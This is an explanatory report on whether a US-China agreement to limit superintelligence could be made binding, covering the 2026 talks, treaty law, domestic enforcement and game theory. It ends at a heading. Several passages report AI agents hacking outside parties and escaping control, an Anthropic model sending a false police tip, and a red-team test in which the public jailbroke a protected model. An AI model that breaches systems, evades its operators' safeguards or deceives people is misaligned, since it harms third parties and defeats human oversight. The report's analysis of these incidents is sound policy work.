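# Can a US-China agreement on superintelligence be made binding without leaving one side exposed?

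## What have the United States and China agreed on advanced AI so far?

The United States and China began government talks on the dangers of AI in 2026. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Those meetings led to a government dialogue on AI, a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, and a spoken understanding that a human should take part in any major military action. Some AI researchers and company heads want the two countries to go further and slow the development of the most advanced systems.

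### Terms

They worry most about superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Frontier AI means the most capable models that exist at a given time. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through a program that adjusts itself to do better. Training takes compute, the processing power of specialised chips. Engineers measure compute either in chips or in total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, carry out about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Five thousand of the same chips would reach that total in 200 days, so limiting the number of chips is different from limiting total FLOP.

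Since September 2026, the US administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general. Trump dislikes the word "artificial", which to him suggests something fake. This much looser sense is easy to confuse with the strict one. A November article by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, uses SI for military planning software, and a few paragraphs later quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, on machines "1000x smarter" than humans. Only Wang was writing about superintelligence in the strict sense. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments covers AI of every kind.

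### Degrees of coordination

Rivals can coordinate on AI in ways that cost them almost nothing, or a great deal. From the least constraining to the most:

- **Incident channel.** Each side warns the other when one of its AI systems does something dangerous, such as breaking into a foreign network. Neither gives up any capability.
- **Shared testing practice.** The two sides compare how they examine models before release. Each may reveal a little about its own models, but stays free to build and release what it likes.
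- **Pacing.** Both deliberately slow the growth of frontier capability without stopping it, for example by holding back the next model until safety work has caught up.
- **A cap on training.** Neither side trains a model with more than an agreed number of FLOP.
- **A halt.** Both stop training new frontier models altogether.

An incident channel and an exchange on testing are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting what either side can build. War on the Rocks (2026), a US publication on defence and strategy, cites the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, as the model case. In 2016 President Barack Obama used it to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the US election. Such measures are easy to drop. In 2023 Russia announced that it would no longer share information on its armed forces under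 the Vienna Document, a European transparency agreement. A side that loses a hotline is not much worse off than before, but under pacing, a cap or a halt, the side that keeps its word gives up time that a rival can gain by cheating.

### From San Francisco to Beijing

Fudan University in Shanghai traces the government talks on AI back to the presidential meeting in San Francisco in November 2023. In November 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers only the decision itself, so both armed forces remain free to use AI in the early warning, intelligence and military advice that lead up to it. War on the Rocks argues that those uses are also risky because a model that invents or distorts a threat can mislead the human who decides. It cites a case from the spring of 2026, during the US operation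 against Iran, when a false intelligence report written by AI brought Washington and Beijing close to war.

The two countries' presidents took up AI again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said they had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, but he gave no date or agenda, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). By July, officials were aiming to hold the talks in September, before Xi's return visit. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described them as the first such dialogue under the Trump administration.

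### The summer of 2026

In July, between the Beijing summit and the September talks, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that internal models had hacked outside parties, the kind of behavior safety researchers had warned of. Both companies paused training on their new models and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank.

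The OpenAI case drew the most attention. A swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, worked together to breach Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests, and on 9 September the company disclosed a fourth break-in. Meta reported a similar escape. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* notes that none of this did significant damage. For diplomats, though, the damage mattered less than who would be blamed. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if such a swarm got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China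 AI safety talks* quotes the passage as part of the case for a hotline.

More than 1,000 staff at AI companies signed an open letter in July, and the number later passed 1,300. They warned that AI capabilities might advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and they urged the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated development is the use of AI models to build their successors, which the signers expected to speed up progress. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. It did not define a mechanism for pacing, as the Center for American Progress points out, so signing it committed nobody to any specific action.

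On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow its improvement of AI models. He cited AI's growing ability to improve itself and the Hugging Face breach, and feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. Pacing would give companies time to make a model safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, he wrote, but it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic would give such evaluators desks, badges and laptops in its offices. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to take up the idea of giving evaluators that kind of access, Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but said the details needed work.

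The four men run companies that compete for the same customers, and it is unclear from The Business Times' report how far any of them would go. Amodei wanted exemptions from US antitrust law so that rivals could coordinate lawfully. He also wanted cooperation with China, because a one-sided slowdown could give the lead to a country that broke its word. The calls for restraint therefore depended on the two governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was to lead the American side in the talks, had already said on 8 September that he ruled out a pause.

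### The Washington summit

The first AI session took place before the presidents met. From 20 to 23 September, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the two countries' trade talks, headed consultations in New York and Washington. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry said afterwards that the two had agreed to establish an AI dialogue under the existing trade mechanism and had held its first session. The American text refers to the "next exchange", which fits the ministry's account better than it fits coverage that treated the November session as the first.

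After Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September, the White House and the Chinese foreign ministry each issued a summary of the results. The White House summary is a fact sheet titled *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Both texts describe, in almost identical words, a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with another round by the end of November, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. But the White House wrote "SI" where the foreign ministry wrote "AI".

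*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026, Axios) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". In a statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", and it continued to write "artificial intelligence". Since the governments gave different accounts of even this minor point, agreeing on a definition of a dangerous model will take some work.

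The Chinese readout also said more about principles. It said the two countries can work together to stop people misusing the technology, and that "AI must be kept under human control". War on the Rocks, which compares the two readouts, quotes those lines only from the Chinese one. They echo the 2024 nuclear statement but are less precise because they cover AI as a whole. Officials can tell whether a person or a machine has the authority to launch a missile, but a company's own engineers may disagree about whether its model is "under control".

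The incident channel still lacks basic terms. Berkowitz noted at the time that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not make clear who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash. Companies would often be the first to know of such an event, so the channel will also depend on what each state requires its companies to report.

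The Center for American Progress had proposed five aims for the September talks: an AI "red phone", an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on pacing, a joint declaration that research on keeping models under control should be public, and a joint statement by the two presidents. At the summit, the two governments agreed to set up the phone line and set a date for more talks. The terms they announced do not include pacing. Trump told reporters the next day that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

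Guo said on 28 September that China welcomes further exchanges with Washington but that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules against Chinese firms renting advanced American chips through data centres abroad, and China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected. The meeting was still friendly. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese readout also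 promised an "action plan" for stable relations in general. The White House had not published a readout when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared a few days later.

The most specific result became public on 20 November, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* includes both versions, which differ in scope. The first would cover even a single drone choosing a single target. The second would allow the drone to make that choice as long as a person had ordered the operation, and it depends on what counts as "major". VOA found that no written statement from the talks contains either version. Xi's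 published remarks on human control are compatible with Bessent's account but do not mention military operations, so the understanding is known only from one side's oral report.

Trump's descriptions were even less specific. In Shenzhen he said that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards, but when reporters asked what that meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, a Czech report. The next day, back in Washington, he said "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". This was new for Trump, who had long maintained that regulation would help China win. But WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a US public radio report, found no details on what the guardrails would be, when they would be negotiated or how they would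 apply.

### The November session and Miami

The more ordinary work was to continue in the dialogue between Bessent and He. Bessent had said in November that he expected the two sides to compare how they evaluate and test advanced models before release, which would go beyond the incident channel. For later sessions, Bessent had mentioned AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

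*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news group UDN, reported that the two governments had set the session for 27 November. Three days before that date, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the meeting as due that month. It has not been confirmed whether the meeting took place or whether it settled anything about testing or the incident channel.

The G20 summit follows on 14 and 15 December at Trump's golf resort near Miami. Trump has said that Xi will attend and meet him there, according to the Russian report *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (AiF, 2026). This would be their fourth meeting of the year and the first obvious occasion to put the "joint guardrails" into writing, though neither leader has promised to do so.

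### The gap between the two sides

How much either country would give up by slowing down depends on how far apart they are, and the officials who talk about this most are not neutral. After the Washington summit, Trump put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", adding that some people said two, but he cited no model or test. Bessent's remark in November that the Chinese are "probably many years behind" was about China's effort to build its own advanced chips. Neither figure is a measurement, and they describe different gaps, so they can't be combined or used interchangeably. A country can be years behind in making chips and much closer in the models it trains on chips that it buys, rents or already owns.

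A proper measure of the lead would count the months between the first American and the first Chinese model to reach the same score on a fixed set of tests. It would still cover only the models that outsiders can examine. The systems that broke out in July were internal, and a company's best unreleased model may be well ahead of anything it sells. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks. But Chan thought an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

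The dialogue and the incident channel do not limit AI development in either country and have no verification or enforcement mechanism, as War on the Rocks observed of the September terms. The Shenzhen understanding concerns the military use of AI, and neither government has published a way to check compliance. The agreements so far allow the United States and China to each train a model of any size, on any number of chips, without telling the other.

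## What would make an agreement between them mandatory?

An agreement between two states can be mandatory in three senses. It can be binding, meaning that it creates obligations under international law, whether or not anyone can enforce them. A government can also write a limit into domestic law and enforce it on its own companies with inspectors, fines and courts. The agreement can also be self-enforcing, meaning that each side keeps it because breaking it would leave that side worse off.

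An agreement can be mandatory in one sense and not in others. The Paris Agreement on climate change, which Finke (2026) mentions in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, is legally binding. Its members had to submit new emissions plans by February 2025, but by September only 57 of 194 had done so, and nobody fined the other 137. Drivers keep to one side of the road even where no police are watching, because a driver who crosses over could hit someone.

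### Courts and police

No court can compel the United States or China to keep a promise about AI. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China has a general acceptance in force. The United States withdrew its own in 1985, while Nicaragua was suing it over American support for rebels. The court ruled for Nicaragua the next year, and the United States vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that called on it to comply. China took no part in the case the Philippines brought over the South China Sea, and it rejected the tribunal's 2016 ruling. Both countries can veto Security Council resolutions, so the Council can't order sanctions against either. A US-China pact could name its own arbitrators, but they would have no police to enforce a ruling against a nuclear power.

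Legal force still makes a violation more embarrassing, gives the other side lawful grounds to respond, and gives officials at home a text to apply. Finke assumes that neither side could shut down the other's chips, and concludes that damage to a state's reputation would be the main reason to comply. A good reputation is most valuable to a state that expects to keep trading with others, and it is uncertain how much a country with far more advanced AI would still gain from trade. A government that expected a decisive lead from cheating might accept the damage to its reputation. A legally binding pact is therefore weak unless it is also self-enforcing, meaning that each side expects to do better by complying than by cheating.

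### Legal forms

The United States can enter an international agreement in four ways.

| Form | Approval in Washington | Binding in international law? | How a later president could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | Yes | By giving the notice that the text requires; presidents have done this without asking the Senate |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities in both houses of Congress | Yes | By notice, though any law that carries it out stays in force until Congress repeals it |
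| Executive agreement | The president alone | Yes | By notice, without Congress |
| Political commitment | The president alone | No | At any time |

The dialogue, the incident channel and the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions all look like political commitments. The State Department considered the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran a political commitment, and Trump left it in 2018 without a vote in Congress.

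A treaty would need 67 votes if all 100 senators took part, but leaving one has proved much easier. When President Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court threw out the case without settling who holds the power to withdraw. President George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty with Russia in 2002 on his own authority. In 2023 Congress passed a law that forbids a president to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It could attach a similar condition to an AI pact, though no court has tested such a law.

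Trump could save time by signing an executive agreement, but a 1961 statute may prevent this. It bars the executive branch from promising to limit American armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except by treaty or with authority from Congress. A cap on training commercial models is not obviously a limit on armaments, but it would look more like one if it also covered the Pentagon's models.

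In China, the State Council, the country's cabinet, handles negotiations, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. Under a 1990 law, these include political treaties and any agreement that conflicts with Chinese law. The State Council can approve many lesser agreements itself. The Standing Committee can also abrogate treaties. The Communist Party controls both bodies, so Xi could have China join or leave a pact with little risk of losing a vote.

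Negotiators on each side have reason to doubt that the other would keep the agreement. The next US president may drop it, and China has no independent court or legislature that could object if Xi quietly ignored it.

### Withdrawal and breach

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets the general rules for leaving a treaty. Under Articles 54 and 56, a party to a treaty with no exit clause can leave only if all the others consent, the parties evidently meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Article 62 also allows withdrawal after an unforeseen change of circumstances, but only if the change removes an essential basis of the parties' consent and radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke thinks this could happen if a country outside the pact gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the pact's members.

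Arms control treaties usually have an exit clause. Under the ABM Treaty and the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), a party could withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, shortened the notice to three months. The party that wants to leave decides whether the events are extraordinary. George W. Bush's main reason for leaving the ABM Treaty was the threat of missiles from terrorists and rogue states, so Russia could not have kept the United States in by complying. An exit clause reassures a state that fears being trapped in a losing position, but it also lets a state leave because it has found a way to win.

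Article 60 covers a party that breaks the treaty without leaving it. A material breach is a repudiation of the treaty that the convention does not permit, or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If one party to a two-state treaty commits a material breach, the other may terminate the treaty or suspend all or part of it. If the treaty has more than two parties, the others must agree unanimously to end it for everyone, but a state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If a breach radically changes the position of every party, as a large violation of a disarmament treaty might, any party except the violator may suspend its own obligations.

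A training run that used twice the permitted FLOP would almost certainly be a material breach of a compute cap, while reporting a data centre three weeks late probably would not. Negotiators could settle many of the cases in between by listing in the agreement which violations count as material. They would also benefit from writing their own suspension procedure. Under Article 65 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the complaining state must give written notice and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. China joined the convention in 1997 but opted out of its procedure for settling disputes over suspension. The United States signed in 1970 and never ratified it, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law.

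A state can also accuse the other of a breach because it wants to stop complying itself. In 2023, Russia announced that it was suspending its participation in New START and alleged American non-compliance. Without evidence that third parties trust, each side can call the other the violator. Even a justified suspension only frees the complying side from the limit, and that side can't recover the months it spent complying while the other cheated.

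### When a pact should end

A limit on AI would also need rules for when to relax it, since both countries would give up large benefits for as long as it lasted. Finke looked at the exit terms of eight earlier agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found that none sets specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. The terms mostly deal with a member that wants to leave before the agreement has reached its goal.

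The paper assumes a pact between China and the members of NATO that caps the compute used to train a model and raises the cap in steps as the parties meet agreed conditions. It judges seven possible conditions by four standards. Finke gives the most weight to accuracy, meaning whether a condition captures the real level of danger even when companies are working hard to satisfy it on paper. The other standards, in descending order of weight, are how much sovereignty the condition leaves to each state, whether everyone can verify that the parties have met it, and whether earlier treaties have used something like it successfully.

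| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
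| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

The most accurate condition, progress in preparedness, is hard to define. It covers research on keeping AI safe and society's ability to withstand cyberattacks or mass unemployment. The members could leave the judgement to a council of experts, but a government may weigh the dangers differently from the council. They could instead require a model to pass a test, but a pass can be misleading, as Finke's example shows. In one trial, paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to get a protected model to give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days.

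The other conditions have simpler faults. If the pact expires on a set date, companies can spend the last year preparing to race. If it ends after a period without incidents, someone who wants to keep it in force could stage one, and a quiet period under the limit is poor evidence that development would be safe without it. A joint global project could become powerful compared with any one state, and any country required to take part could delay the end of the pact by staying out.

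Finke proposes imposing the cap at once and writing the conditions for relaxing it later. The pact would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose those conditions. If the members could not agree on them by then, they could extend the pact by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw after extraordinary events on four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest-built frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. A member that gave notice when an outsider began building would therefore be free to respond by the time the outsider finished.

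These terms would work less well between the United States and China alone. An extension needs both signatures, so a side that wanted the pact to lapse could reject every proposed condition and wait out the five years. The notice period would also protect the other side less than it seems to. Before giving notice, a government could buy chips and build data centres that the pact allows for other uses, then start a large training run the day its withdrawal took effect. Its rival would have four months to match preparations that might have taken a year. The case for a withdrawal clause would be stronger, though, because every other country would be outside the pact. Finke would leave the clause out only if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

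### American companies

A pact would also have to bind the companies that train the models. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that American courts can apply a treaty as domestic law only if its own terms give it that effect or Congress passes a statute to implement it. Without a statute, the United States would still be bound under international law. If it had promised that nobody on its territory would exceed a cap, one company's training run could put the country in breach.

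So far Washington has mostly relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company is to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check that this monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

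CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines the White House announced on 3 December. The companies are to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The accord does not limit how large a model they train or how fast they improve it.

The government also tests new models before release. Under an executive order of June 2026, companies can give it access to a frontier model for up to 30 days beforehand. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that the order states that nothing in the programme is mandatory or part of a licensing regime. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the testing standards are confidential, and that neither the government nor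 the company has to publish the results or even disclose that a test took place. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls the programme a "de facto" licensing system.

A company might well hesitate to refuse. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using the company's two most advanced models. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the company disabled customer access to both. *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to address security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Washington can therefore act against a company within days without a special AI law. But the order only controlled who could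 use two finished models, and a cap on training would require power over models that don't exist yet.

Washington also lacks a reliable way to learn what the companies know. No federal law generally requires them to report dangerous behaviour by a model, as CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explained in September. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. California requires large developers to publish how they assess the risk of losing control of a model, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may not be covered by either rule.

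In October the White House task force on AI said that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents, but the task force is not a regulator, as the researchers Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin pointed out in a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. Federal agencies then published guidance on "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's safeguards. The guidance covers near misses and asks companies to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. It is also voluntary, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). A frank report can also help someone sue or prosecute the company, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the report vague.

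A legal duty to report wouldn't help with incidents that the company has missed. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police heard of it in early October. If the tip had gone to an office in Shanghai, the US government could not have reported it through the incident channel for more than two months. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments need domestic reporting systems before they can agree on when to notify each other.

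### Bills before Congress

Several bills would replace these promises with legal requirements. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would give developers of the most capable models seven days to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department. The department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain a way to shut down their systems.

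*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, or limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models".

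A US-China limit on training would need this last power most. Compute is an input, so under the SAFE AI Act the regulator could order every American developer to stay within an agreed number of FLOP. A rule that applied only at release would miss a model that a company trained but kept for its own research. But most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, so if Trump signed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. The commerce secretary could, however, issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately.

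Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. According to a summary quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), their bill covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance. This threshold is much lower than one that covers only AI that far exceeds the best humans. If the bill became law and a pact with China used the higher threshold, American companies would have to stop earlier than Chinese companies.

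None of these proposals is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that no part of an earlier bipartisan package had reached the House floor by 17 September, although eleven bills had passed committee. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer.

### Chinese companies

China already has mandatory rules for AI. Over the past four years, its regulators have built a system of registration and testing for AI models, with technical standards written by experts from industry, universities and government. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls China's AI regulations the most extensive and detailed in the world and finds that they did not dramatically slow innovation. The early rules protected the state's control of information. Later ones cover the labelling of AI-generated content, companion chatbots and, increasingly,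 AI agents.

These rules would not by themselves enforce a cap on training. The main regulation on generative AI, in force since August 2023, covers services offered to the public in mainland China and exempts models that a company or institute develops and uses without offering them to the public. A laboratory could therefore train a very large model for internal use without registering it under that regulation. To enforce a cap, Beijing would have to extend the rules from a model's public output to the compute used to train it.

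China would also have to decide which agency is in charge. Lee and Hedlin's commentary in Delo says oversight is split among the Cyberspace Administration, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Science and Technology and other bodies. Some of these agencies lack the technical skill to judge a frontier model. Many of the experts with that skill work in private institutes, which can't demand access to a company's best models or internal logs. The government has sent officials from the Cyberspace Administration and the National Development and Reform Commission to labs to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. Lee and Hedlin suggest that the Cyberspace Administration could set the safety and reporting rules while technical bodies develop and confirm the tests.

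China's government has more power over its companies than the US government does, and could probably impose a limit sooner once it decided to. But strong control over companies doesn't reassure a rival that doubts the government's own intentions. If either government decided to break the agreement, its own regulators would be unlikely to stop it, and a state laboratory could do the prohibited work.

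### Voluntary measures first

Sheehan thinks that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now and that the two countries should start with what he calls AI safety in parallel. Each would make its own systems safer for its own sake, whatever the other did, and the two would compare threats and testing methods. He would share, even with an adversary, a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. American officials couldn't simply take a Chinese colleague's word that Beijing took a risk seriously, but over several meetings they could tell whether the Chinese side had thought hard about it. Without such contact, each government is likely to assume that the other is ignoring safety.

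Sheehan also opposes loosening American chip export controls in exchange for safety measures, because a country that adopts safety measures as a concession will do so half-heartedly. But a binding pact is hard to negotiate without such bargaining.

War on the Rocks reaches a similar conclusion from the state of arms control. New START expired in February 2026, and the great powers show little interest in replacing it. AI has so many civilian uses that cheating is hard to detect, and governments are reluctant to give up a technology whose military value they can't yet estimate. Voluntary arrangements can also expand over time. The 1963 hotline helped Washington and Moscow avoid misunderstandings during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and led to permanent risk reduction centres in 1987, which began handling cyber crises in 2013.

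The main objection to voluntary measures is that countries keep to them only while doing so requires little sacrifice. Russia stopped sharing military information under the Vienna Document after invading Ukraine, when its neighbours most needed it. Sheehan concedes that safety in parallel "might well prove insufficient", depending on how the technology develops. Under that approach, each country does what already serves its own interest, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, since an accident would harm the country that built it. Pacing, however, means holding back a model that would put a country ahead, which may not serve that country's interest. War on the Rocks adds that negotiating voluntary measures can become an end in itself.

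The strength of this objection depends on how much time there is. If the most dangerous systems are a decade away, a few years of exchanges could build the knowledge a binding pact would need. Amodei warned in September of a serious danger within six to twelve months, and a dialogue that meets every few months could still be defining its terms when that danger arrived. Lee and Hedlin expect binding and verifiable agreements to take a long time, and want both governments to reform their domestic rules in the meantime. A law requiring companies to report incidents and training runs would help the incident channel now, and a later cap on training could not work without such a law.

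## Why does each side fear being the only one to comply?

Under a pact that capped AI training, a country that complied would fall behind one that secretly cheated, and Washington and Beijing each fear being the one that falls behind. Wagman (2026) concludes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that holding back makes sense for either country only if it is confident enough that the other is holding back too. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how much confidence is enough.

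### The prisoner's dilemma

In the simplest version, each country either complies with the pact or races, without knowing what the other has chosen. If one races while the other complies, the racing country scores 4, because it may gain a lasting lead, and the complying country scores 0. Each scores 3 if both comply and 1 if both race. In each cell below, the first number is the American score and the second is the Chinese one.

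| | China complies | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US complies | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China complies, the United States scores 4 by racing and 3 by complying. If China races, the United States scores 1 by racing and 0 by complying. Racing is better either way, so Washington doesn't need to guess what Beijing will do. The same is true for China. Both therefore race and score 1, although each would score 3 if both complied.

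This is the prisoner's dilemma, which two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation devised in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately, and each does better by betraying the other, whether or not the other stays silent. Promising to stay silent doesn't help, because each would still do better by breaking the promise.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses a formal model to argue that each country in the AI race has reason to fear pausing alone. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, a lower bar than superintelligence. The paper defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a number that reflects how hostile the two are. In the model, a country that pauses alone becomes less secure at once, while the danger of losing control of AI lies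 in the future, so both countries cut safety work to the minimum. But the formula has no term for a disaster that would strike both countries, and adding a large enough one could reverse the result.

### The stag hunt

An unsafe race may end in disaster for the winner too. Suppose this risk lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 2 and the other scores stay the same.

| | China complies | China races |
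|---|---|---|
| US complies | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States now does better by complying if China complies, and by racing if China races. Let *p* be the probability that China complies. Complying is then worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. The two are equal when *p* is one half, so the United States should comply if it thinks China is at least as likely to comply as to race.

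Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. If both countries comply, or both cheat, neither gains by switching alone, so both outcomes are stable. In a stag hunt, a country breaks the pact only out of fear that the other will, so inspections that raised *p* from 40% to 60% would change its decision. In a prisoner's dilemma, those inspections would change its decision only if they also led to a penalty for cheating.

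Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), argue that AI competition between the two countries looks more like a stag hunt than a race. In a stag hunt, each side does best by cooperating if the other does too. Here, one benefit of cooperating is preventing mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other. The argument fits a hotline for incidents, which a country would gain little by abandoning. It is less convincing for a cap on training, because a country that broke the cap alone might take the lead. The cap could therefore be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by breaking the agreement whatever the other does.

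### The chance of being caught

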